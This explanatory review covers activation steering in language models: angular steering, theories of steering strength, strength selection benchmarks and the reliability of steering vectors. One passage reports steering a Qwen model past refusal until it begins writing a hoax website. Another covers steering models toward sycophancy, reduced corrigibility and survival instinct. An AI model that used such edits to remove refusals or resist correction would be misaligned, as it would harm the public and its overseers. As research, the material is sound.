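The dot product of the current stream with $s$ sets how far to push the stream along $d$. If $d = (0, 1)$ and $s = (1, -1)$, a stream at (2, 1) moves to (2, 2), one at (2, 2) does not move, and one at (2, 3) moves to (2, 2). For the clinic, such a map could in principle bring casual answers up to a chosen level of formality and leave answers already at that level unchanged, whereas a fixed vector would push them all equally. If $d$ has length 1 and $s = -d$, the map removes the stream's component along $d$, which is called directional ablation.

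A case from November 2026 shows that such a map can also be written into a model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters better at mathematics by editing its weight matrices, without training it, and a widely read article presented this as a new way to program neural networks. According to *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), the edit is equivalent to activation steering. The Qwen model often got stuck in loops, so Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and computed a direction from them. Astra's edit to the MLP output matrices moves activations along that direction by an amount that depends linearly on the activations.

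The reanalysis found that training the vector that measures the activations, while leaving the direction unchanged, improved the edit further. Astra's short synthetic texts also gave a substantially better direction than the Qwen model's own output. Both findings come from one small model with an unusually specific fault, so they are weak evidence about properties such as formality.

### Rotation instead of addition

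Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 normalise the residual stream before every attention and MLP block, so each block receives the stream's direction but not its length. Adding a vector changes both, and how much a given strength changes the direction depends on the stream's original length. Vu and Nguyen therefore rotate the stream by a chosen angle and keep its length.

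In a two-dimensional example, the residual stream is (2, 1) and formality lies along the second axis, 63 degrees away. Adding (0, 4) gives (2, 5), which is 22 degrees from the axis and more than twice as long as the original. Rotating the original to the same angle gives (0.83, 2.08) and keeps its length. The next block normalises both vectors, so it receives the same input either way. But the longer vector stays in the stream, so whatever later layers add changes its direction less.

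Rotation can also turn the stream to any angle from the chosen direction, in a full circle. Addition can only bring the stream closer to that direction or, with a negative strength, closer to its opposite, however large the strength. Directional ablation always leaves the stream at 90 degrees to the direction.

Vu and Nguyen rotate activations by a chosen angle within a plane. They find the plane's first direction with a difference of means. In their main experiment, they compare activations on 416 harmful instructions and 512 harmless ones, which gives a direction for refusal. They compute a candidate direction at each normalisation step and keep the one most similar to the rest. A second direction completes the plane. They argue that rotation limits interference because it leaves every direction outside the plane unchanged. But plain addition changes only one direction before normalisation,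 so rotation's advantage must come from keeping the activation's length constant.

In one example, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters received a request to create a hoax website that would cause panic. At a steering angle of 20 degrees, it refused. At 100 degrees it agreed but offered only a fictional description, and at 200 degrees it began to write the hoax. At 300 degrees it called the request unethical and offered to help with an accurate website instead. The angle changed the kind of answer as well as the model's willingness to comply, so increasing it does not simply make the model refuse more or less.

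Vu and Nguyen report robust control of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with little loss on general language tasks. Most of their evidence concerns refusal and emotion, which are easier to recognise in an answer than a small increase in formality.

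## How the strength of a steering vector changes the output

As the strength of a steering vector rises, the behaviour it targets tends to increase slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Raising the strength of a formality vector in the clinic's model from 1 to 2 therefore usually won't make the answers twice as formal. Some words that become more likely at a low strength also become less likely at a higher one. The damage to the rest of the model's writing follows a different curve from the targeted behaviour.

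### A theory of steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive these curves for a simplified language model. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept, that the text before the next token contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely after a text that shares its concept. The model stores one vector for each text and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get the logits, with no layers in between. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means.

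The researchers accept that this is unrealistic, since an abstract concept such as formality rarely matches a fixed list of words. But the assumptions make the effect of any strength easy to compute. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after texts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts without it. If $p(z)$ is the token's probability before steering, its probability at strength $\alpha$ is

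$$q_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

*Towards understanding steering strength* (Garreau, 2026), a talk on the same work, gives an equivalent formula. It is the logit bias formula with a bias of $\alpha M(z)$ on every token, so the theory describes a vector added just before the output.

The four verbs that could follow "The clinic will" might each have a different $M$. If "inform" were 2.7 times as likely after formal texts as after casual ones, its $M$ would be 1. If "notify" were 7.4 times as likely, its $M$ would be 2. "Call" would have an $M$ of 0 if it were equally likely after both, and "tell" would have an $M$ of −1 if it were 2.7 times as likely after casual texts.

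| Strength | tell | call | inform | notify | Both formal verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.276 | 0.455 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.865 | 0.98 |

Increasing the steering strength towards formality eventually makes "inform" less likely, even though it is a formal verb. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all the tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average starts at −0.49 and rises with the strength, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$. "Call" ($M = 0$) peaks when the average reaches 0, at a strength of 0.58, and "inform" ($M = 1$) peaks when it reaches 1, at a strength of 1.42. Only "notify"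 never becomes less likely, because it has the highest $M$.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a token's probability normally rises and then falls as the steering strength increases, and that tokens outside the target concept always peak before tokens inside it. They consider this useful for steering, because there is a range of strengths in which unwanted tokens become less likely while wanted ones become more likely. At low strengths, however, unwanted tokens can also become more likely. For example, setting the strength to 0.5 to make text slightly more formal also makes the model more likely to output a promise of a phone call.

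The last column follows an S-shaped curve. The first half-point of strength adds 15 percentage points to the formal verbs' share, the second adds 23, and the whole step from 2 to 3 adds only 10. The theory gives a curve of this general type for any target concept. Higher strength also reduces variety, which the total does not show, and a model that always picks the same word soon writes badly. The two formal verbs are equally common at strength 1, but "notify" accounts for 88% of the formal choices at strength 3.

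### Why the damage starts small

To measure harm to the model as a whole, the theory uses cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that really come next in a text. A model that predicts text well has a low cross-entropy. For small strengths, steering increases it by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

averaged over texts, which is the same rule as for the KL divergence of a small steering vector. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum and a small step away from a minimum costs almost nothing.

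In the clinic example, the variance is 0.62. A strength of 0.1 increases the formal verbs' share by 2.3 points and cross-entropy by about 0.003. A strength of 0.2 increases them by 4.9 points and about 0.013. Doubling the strength therefore roughly doubles the gain in share but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, so weaker steering does less harm for each point gained.

Steering can improve a real model's performance on a task when the vector corrects a fault in the model, as GPT-6 Astra's edit did for the small Qwen model that kept repeating itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance" because they assume the model is already perfect.

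### What changes in a real transformer

Normalisation limits how much a transformer's attention and MLP blocks can add to the residual stream in response to a steering vector, however large the vector is. The vector itself can be scaled without limit, so at very high strengths it outweighs everything else in the stream, and the logits approach those it would produce alone.

At a very large strength, the prompt no longer affects the output. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the vector (1, 3) on its own gives "inform" the highest score, so the model would rank "inform" first after any text, even where the correct next word is "Friday". Increasing the strength further cannot make the output much worse, so the theory predicts that cross-entropy levels off.

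The researchers tested these predictions on 11 models, from a small GPT model to models with several billion parameters, and on 12 concepts, including evil, joy, lying and mathematics. They built each vector from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in every model as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, and it flattened out at large strengths.

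Concept presence matched the theory less consistently. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had a Gemma model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped. In the exceptions, the most likely next token over some range of strengths was a punctuation mark such as a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated before the concept could appear. So the concept can appear less often as the strength rises, even though the simplified theory rules this out for the target concept as a whole.

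The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. For the concept "evil", the words that dominated at high strengths included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly". But the plots cover only the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200, so they don't show how the rest of the vocabulary behaves. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest $M$ will dominate. This held at the final layer but generally not at intermediate ones, where one would expect a theory without layers to fail. The experiments support the predicted shapes of the curves, but a developer still has to measure where the curves bend for a given model and vector.

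The bends also depend on the text so far, because the starting probabilities do. No single strength is best for every prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the observation that the same vector can work on one sample and fail on another.

### One direction, four behaviours

So far a higher strength has meant more of the same concept, up to the point where the text breaks down. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction. A 2024 update on interpretability from Anthropic split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that adding two concepts' vectors represents both concepts together. The second is that a vector's length represents the concept's intensity. For example, a passage that might be about Monday has a shorter vector in the Monday direction than one that clearly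 is.

Hewitt built a counterexample to each. For the claim about intensity, he used gradient descent to train a single vector $v$ together with four strengths. The model performed a different task at each strength, and only that task. The task at the first strength might be writing with negative sentiment about a weekly visit to the corner shop. A developer who tried that strength would label the direction "negative sentiment" and expect a higher strength to give gloomier text, but it would produce something unrelated.

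The two vectors described in the previous section are the counterexample to the claim about addition, because each steers for one task but together they steer for a third. In both cases, the vector works in the condition where it was tested, but using that test to predict its effect in another condition gives the wrong answer.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent can find a vector that the model never uses to represent a concept. For example, one vector might raise the logits of gloomy words by 3 and of French words by 2, while another raises formal words by 3 and French words by 2. If the three groups start level, the first vector alone makes the model favour gloomy words, and the second makes it favour formal ones. Adding both vectors raises gloomy and formal words by 3 each and French words by 4, so the model favours French words. The effects add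 linearly. Each vector already raised French words, but testing it alone didn't reveal this because it raised another group more.

A mixture can also reproduce the pattern in the other experiment. If the four verbs started with logits of 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0 and kept their values of $M$ from the table, "tell" would be the most likely below a strength of 0.5, "call" from 0.5 to 1, "inform" from 1 to 1.5, and "notify" beyond that. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore argue that concepts are directions and that Hewitt's vectors are not concepts. It is much less clear whether whole behaviours in a real model replace one another for the same simple reason.

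Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are less natural than a difference of means, and rejects it. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. He adds that trained vectors get better results, which would be strange if they matched the model's workings less well. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he grants that such a definition may exist.

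The reply is strongest against people who use differences of means. The formality vector that also encoded length was a mixture too, and it came from ordinary examples. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) provides some evidence that such mixtures are common. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features should turn up the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder could be the cause, since Jørgensen and Hansen found that the choice and labelling of features makes a large difference. But the result doesn't support the idea that vectors which steer well must be concept directions.

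The output vectors of single neurons are perhaps the best candidates for a natural direction, since Shone and Dunlap rarely saw a neuron add two unrelated concepts at once. But that finding is about activations that occur when the model reads ordinary text. Steering can push much harder along the same direction than any text does, and Hewitt's result is a reason to check what happens at those strengths.

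Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear classifiers work surprisingly well, but he advises testing an intervention thoroughly instead of relying on the hypothesis to predict what it will do. For a formality vector, this means testing at the strength the clinic will use, and testing again if that strength changes.

### Choosing a strength and freezing it

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that developers first find the strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then test lower strengths for the one that gives the most concept presence without exceeding a fixed limit on quality loss. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses a similar search and then tests the chosen settings on new data.

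The study covers two Llama models, one Mistral model and one Qwen model, all instruction-tuned and with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It steers them towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each test question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The score is the probability the model gives to that answer when it must choose between the two.

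The vectors for different behaviours have different lengths, so the study first rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length, $m$. It then reports each strength relative to $r$, the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m}{r}$$

Relative strength allows comparisons between layers, although comparing models of different sizes raises further problems. It measures only the size of the push, but the effect also depends on the direction. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector had almost no effect on the behaviours, and neither did random vectors that changed the next-token distribution on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence.

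The search first picks the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, without measuring any other ability. It then tries raw strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 at that layer, and keeps the one with the largest gain among those that keep the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks under a cap. The benchmarks are MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene). The layer and strength are then frozen. If they fail on new questions, the result is recorded as a failure and the search is not repeated.

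The cap applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval on each benchmark, so a setting can break it even when the measured loss is within the cap. Suppose steering makes 5% of 1,500 answers newly correct and another 5% newly incorrect. The measured loss is zero, but the interval includes losses of up to roughly 1.5 points. The setting therefore breaks a cap of one point but satisfies a cap of three.

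The gains in behaviour carried over almost fully to new questions. Across the 109 different non-zero settings that the search selected, steering moved the average score by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and by 0.124 on new ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, so the settings ranked in nearly the same order on both sets of questions.

Accuracy was the main weakness. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations to steer. A setting passed both tests if the gain in the behaviour appeared again on new questions and every loss on new benchmark questions stayed under the cap.

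| Cap on lost accuracy | Combinations with a non-zero strength | Passed both tests | Share of non-zero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the strictest cap, one point, the search found no usable setting for 32 of the 56 combinations and left the model unsteered. Of the 24 settings it did select, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the cap, so steering worked in 16% of all combinations. It is hard to tell how much of this failure reflects real damage because, according to the study, statistical uncertainty alone can make a harmless setting fail when the margin is so narrow. Raising the cap from three points to five made little difference.

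Pass rates also differed between models. Under the one-point cap, four of Mistral's five settings passed both tests, but none of Llama 2's three did. Under the three-point cap, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, at 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had one of the highest, at 12 of 14.

The procedure searches for the largest gain within the budget, which suits someone who wants as little sycophancy as possible. Someone who wants slightly more formal text needs the smallest strength that reaches a stated level. Steps of 0.5 might well skip that strength, since one such step more than doubles the formal share in the table of verbs.

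### Safe on the benchmarks, worse elsewhere

A cap protects only the abilities that someone measures. The study evaluated the settings selected under the three-point cap on two tests that were not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and this increase was strongly correlated with relative strength (rank correlation 0.82).

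The mathematics figure is imprecise because each model answered only 64 problems, so a fall of ten points is just six or seven more wrong answers. Only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually, but the average is still more than three times the cap.

The format of the protected benchmarks probably explains some of the gap. In a multiple-choice test, a model's answer is correct as long as the right option stays the most probable. If steering cuts that option's probability from 0.90 to 0.60, accuracy doesn't change, but perplexity rises. A mathematics problem takes many tokens to solve, so small errors compound. The clinic's answers are more like the mathematics problems in this respect, since one wrong token can change the day.

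The behaviour itself can also differ when the model writes freely. The study gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again under the three-point cap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
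| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal produced slightly less refusal than no steering, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings, and a difference as small as that between 2.62 and 2.51 may be noise. Even so, these vectors had been chosen because they changed the probability of the right answer in a choice between two, and for two of the three behaviours that effect was a poor predictor of what the model wrote.

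In 12 of 288 sets of replies, at least one reply was still going after 4,096 tokens, so the study had to leave those sets out of the scores. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when the vector pushed against refusal and five when it pushed towards hallucination. The settings that produced them had all met the accuracy cap during selection.

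## Why a steering vector works on some prompts and behaviours and not others

A vector that makes the clinic's answers more formal on average can still make some of them more casual. Each patient receives only one answer, so the clinic needs an effect that holds on nearly every prompt. Tests of individual examples show that steering is often not that consistent, and that it works much more reliably for some behaviours than others.

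### Measuring reliability

Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. The model chooses with a single token, such as "A" or "B". Let $z^+$ be the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and $z^-$ the logit of the other one. The effect of steering on one example is the change in the gap between them:

$$\Delta = (z^+ - z^-)_{\text{steered}} - (z^+ - z^-)_{\text{unsteered}}$$

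The average of $\Delta$ over many examples gives the size of the effect. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measures reliability by the share of examples with a negative $\Delta$, where steering pushed the model away from the behaviour.

The table gives invented values of $\Delta$ for two formality vectors.

| Question about | Letter of the formal answer | Steady vector | Uneven vector |
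|---|---|---|---|
| A blood test | B | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An appointment | B | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| A prescription | B | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| Parking | A | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| A bill | A | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Visiting hours | A | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| **Average** | | **+1.0** | **+1.0** |
| **Share pushed the wrong way** | | **0%** | **50%** |

The two averages are identical, but the uneven vector makes the formal answer less likely on half of the questions.

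The share of negative values has weaknesses too. A fall of 0.01 counts the same as a fall of 2. Random changes would be negative about half the time, so a share near 50% suggests a vector with no consistent effect rather than one that points backwards. A positive $\Delta$ may also leave the model's choice unchanged. If the gap rises from −3 to −2, the probability of the formal answer rises only from 5% to 12%, assuming the model chooses between only these two answers.

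### Examples that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, most of which covered a single personality trait or attitude, and applied the vectors to chat models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. In several datasets, steering shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the examples. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hid such reversals.

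Part of the cause was whether the answer was labelled A or B. The uneven vector in the table shows how this can happen. It pushes towards formality exactly as the steady vector does, but it also adds 1.5 in favour of the letter B. When the formal answer is A, the push towards B outweighs the push towards formality. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in their training examples, which should have cancelled any such preference. The vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between behaviours. This bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

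Tan and colleagues also added messages to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors built without these messages usually still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the message, which is a drawback when the goal is a behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

Braun and colleagues tested whether better training examples would help by trying seven formats on 36 of the datasets with Llama 2 7B. In the simplest format, a training pair is two copies of a question, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, each followed by a different answer. Other formats added an instruction, five worked examples, or both. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the format, between 29% and 43% of examples moved the wrong way. That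 share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), compares the vectors from the seven formats in more detail. Their directions often differed greatly, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever format he used. The formats agreed much less on which individual examples were easy to steer, and for some pairs of formats the correlation was negative. The behaviour therefore largely determines how many examples go wrong, but the choice of vector affects which ones. Collecting more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because most of the vectors had almost stopped changing after 150 examples.

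Other prompts barely respond to steering but do not reverse. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 affected nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", but Tan and colleagues use that term for reversals, so the paper's figure is not comparable with the roughly one third that Braun and colleagues found.

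### Agreement between training examples

A difference of means is a good summary only if the individual differences are similar. Suppose two training pairs for formality give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), they are just as long, but their larger components cancel. The average is then (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the resulting vector describes neither pair well.

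Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. A second measure, how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation, predicted the same things. They project every activation onto the line through the two averages and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projections with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4, and with bell-shaped distributions only 2% of the positive examples fall on the negative side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and 31% do.

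These results come from one model released in 2023. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested similar predictors on six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with the steering effect ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models and was 0.76 overall, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation.

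Part of that correlation may come from how the effect is measured. Bhattarai and Alhanai measure the effect as the change in the logit gap per unit of steering strength. A longer vector has a larger effect at the same strength, and it also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Vector length is less likely to distort the share of reversals, because lengthening a vector makes a small effect larger without changing its sign. The link that Braun and colleagues found between agreement and reversals is therefore stronger evidence that the geometry matters.

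To find out why the signal-to-noise ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested it on artificial activations that mixed a known "true" direction with others. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, and only −0.33 with the number of other directions active at once. They conclude that the ratio works because it indicates whether the vector points in the right direction. The experiment assumes that such a direction exists, but Hewitt's counterexamples call that into question for real models.

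A result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found no relationship between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the success of steering (correlation −0.045). But they used the raw size of the difference, without dividing by the spread of the examples, so a large but inconsistent difference would have counted as good separation. It is also unclear which difference they measured, because the paper describes it once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. They measured success by how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour, which also depends on how strongly the model showed it before steering. The result is therefore stronger evidence against predicting success from the size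 of the difference than against predicting it from measures of consistency.

### Differences between kinds of behaviour and between models

The effect of steering varied widely with the target across the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested. A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 100 for the target trait. Personality traits such as extraversion averaged 90.8, harmful tendencies such as deception 71.3, personas such as a pirate 67.1, and public figures such as Marie Curie 51.4.

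They suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but cannot supply knowledge. The same model scored 89.1 on public figures when a prompt named the person, so it had the knowledge, but the vector failed to elicit it. All the vectors acted at layer 15, though, and some behaviours might have been easier to steer at another layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best layer depends heavily on the concept, so testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when a strong vector exists.

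The settings that work also change from one model to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, though not with difference-of-means vectors. Most of their experiments used two methods that compress worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, into a vector meant to let the model do the task without the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector is a residual stream recorded while the model read the examples, and it replaces the stream at one layer.

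Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy with each vector to the accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows for how many combinations of model and task the vector recovered at least half, at least 90% or all of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
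| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best result from a wide range of settings. In the task of naming a country's capital, a Mistral model needed 128 attention heads before the function vector had any effect, whereas the original work on another model found that about ten were enough.

A third method in the study, DoLa, favours tokens that gain probability between an earlier layer and the last one, which is meant to make answers more factual. On a test of truthfulness, it clearly helped the Llama 1 and Pythia models, but it gave the other eight little or no improvement and lowered some of their scores. The original DoLa study tested only Llama 1. A method that works on one model may therefore need a new search on another, or may not work there at all.

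### From a broad instruction to an exact one

"Be more formal" leaves the model many ways to comply, while "use the word *inform*" leaves one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested how control changes between these extremes. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail:

| Level | What it specifies | Sentiment example | Language example |
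|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What to express | Show enthusiasm | Be more redundant |
| 2 | How to express it | Use celebratory emphasis | Paraphrase each point at once |
| 3 | The exact wording | Include "hooray" | Include "(i.e.," |

Each level has eight targets in each of the three areas, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per target. Every question comes with one answer that meets the target and one that doesn't, and the two differ in as few words as possible.

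Xu and colleagues tested three ways to build a vector on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first takes the difference of means, the second uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction of the activation differences, and the third, RePS, trains a vector on the pairs of answers. For comparison, they also described the target in a prompt, with or without three example pairs. GPT-4.1 mini marked each answer from 0 to 4 on the target, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table averages the overall scores over the three areas and the three models.

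| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |

Xu and colleagues describe a loss of control as targets become finer. With the difference of means, this loss is sudden. The method controls the general aim and the manner of expression equally well, but almost completely fails to produce an exact word (level 3). On Llama, its level 3 score for sentiment was 0.00. Increasing the steering strength didn't solve this, because the target often stayed absent even as the rest of the answer got worse.

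The trained vector did better at level 3, with 1.92 on Gemma and about 1.0 on the other two models. Some vectors can therefore make an exact phrase more likely, and the failure is partly due to how the difference of means finds its direction. Another likely reason is that a fixed vector acts at every token, while "hooray" belongs in only one or two places. A push strong enough to produce the word once may also disturb the choice of every other token.

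The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers chose each vector's strength using just five validation questions per target, and a language model marked the answers. The researchers don't claim to have found the best settings, especially at levels 2 and 3. But the fall from 2.80 to 0.13 is far too large for a slightly better strength or a stricter judge to explain.

A second study found a similar pattern. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts and labelled 1.4 million results, counting an attempt as a success if the answer made sense and showed the concept. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded 9% to 12% of the time on surface features such as capital letters or emojis, compared with 21% to 30% on habits of discourse such as asking a clarifying question, and 20% to 27% on personas and topics. The rates are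 low partly because they include attempts at 45 steering strengths, many of them too weak or too strong. For example, on a prompt about machine learning, a weak emoji vector produced an ordinary sentence and a strong one produced only emojis.

The range of strengths that worked varied between concepts, from narrow to wide, and varied less between prompts. Bas and Novak steered double spacing successfully, so not every surface feature is hard to steer, but their vector for capital letters often did worse than a prompt.

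### Predicting success before steering

Trying every layer and strength for every behaviour is expensive, so a forecast would be useful. The method in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which reads a middle layer through the unembedding matrix to choose a layer, can also estimate whether a concept can be steered at all. For each layer $\ell$, it computes

$$A(\ell) = \frac{\text{prompts for which the correct token ranks first at layer } \ell}{\text{all prompts}}$$

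The forecast uses the peak value of $A$ across layers. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this peak had a rank correlation of between 0.86 and 0.91 with the largest rise in the target token's probability on five models. "Continent" had a peak of about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B. Concepts about odd and even numbers mostly had peaks below 0.05, and steering typically changed the target's probability by less than 0.01. The suggested rule is to expect almost no effect when the peak is below 0.05 and to try steering when it is above 0.1.

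Steering can fail even when the activations contain the concept. On Gemma 2 2B, a trained classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet adding the difference of means at early layers had no effect on the answer. The information was there, but not in a form that could directly affect the model's output. Braun's thesis reports a milder case, in which a behaviour steered poorly even though a classifier could find a direction that separated the examples completely. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a more worrying one, in which directions that separate examples very well can produce the opposite behaviour when added to the activations, so a developer who relied on separation alone could choose the wrong sign.

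The high correlations also have limits. Including many concepts with a peak near zero makes any forecast look good, because those concepts hardly move. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 or more on three of the models, but only about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. The 24 concepts also share a format, with two answers and similar numbers of examples. When the author compared concepts that differed in these respects, as a developer choosing between formality, brevity and politeness would, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

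Steering can have little effect even when the value is high. A concept about gender reached 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. The study's explanation is that the starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement, although a rise to 0.8 would have been possible in principle. For geography, steering at the recommended layer produced only 0.1% of the effect at the best layer. The main tests all used single-token answers, so they can't show whether a formal paragraph will stay coherent or keep its dates under steering.

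Other methods predict steerability from the vectors themselves. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* measures how well the training differences agree at the last token of the prompt, and finds that steering more often works well at layers with high agreement. For sparse autoencoder features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction. This predicts steerability only modestly, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value.

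None of these measures can predict the result on a particular prompt, because each gives a single value for a whole behaviour, layer or feature. Fan and colleagues get closer by starting to steer and checking the first few tokens. Their predictor, SteerBoost, compares the model's activations with and without the vector on the same text, at several layers and at up to four of the first six tokens. A set of decision trees then predicts whether the full answer will show too little of the concept, succeed or become incoherent.

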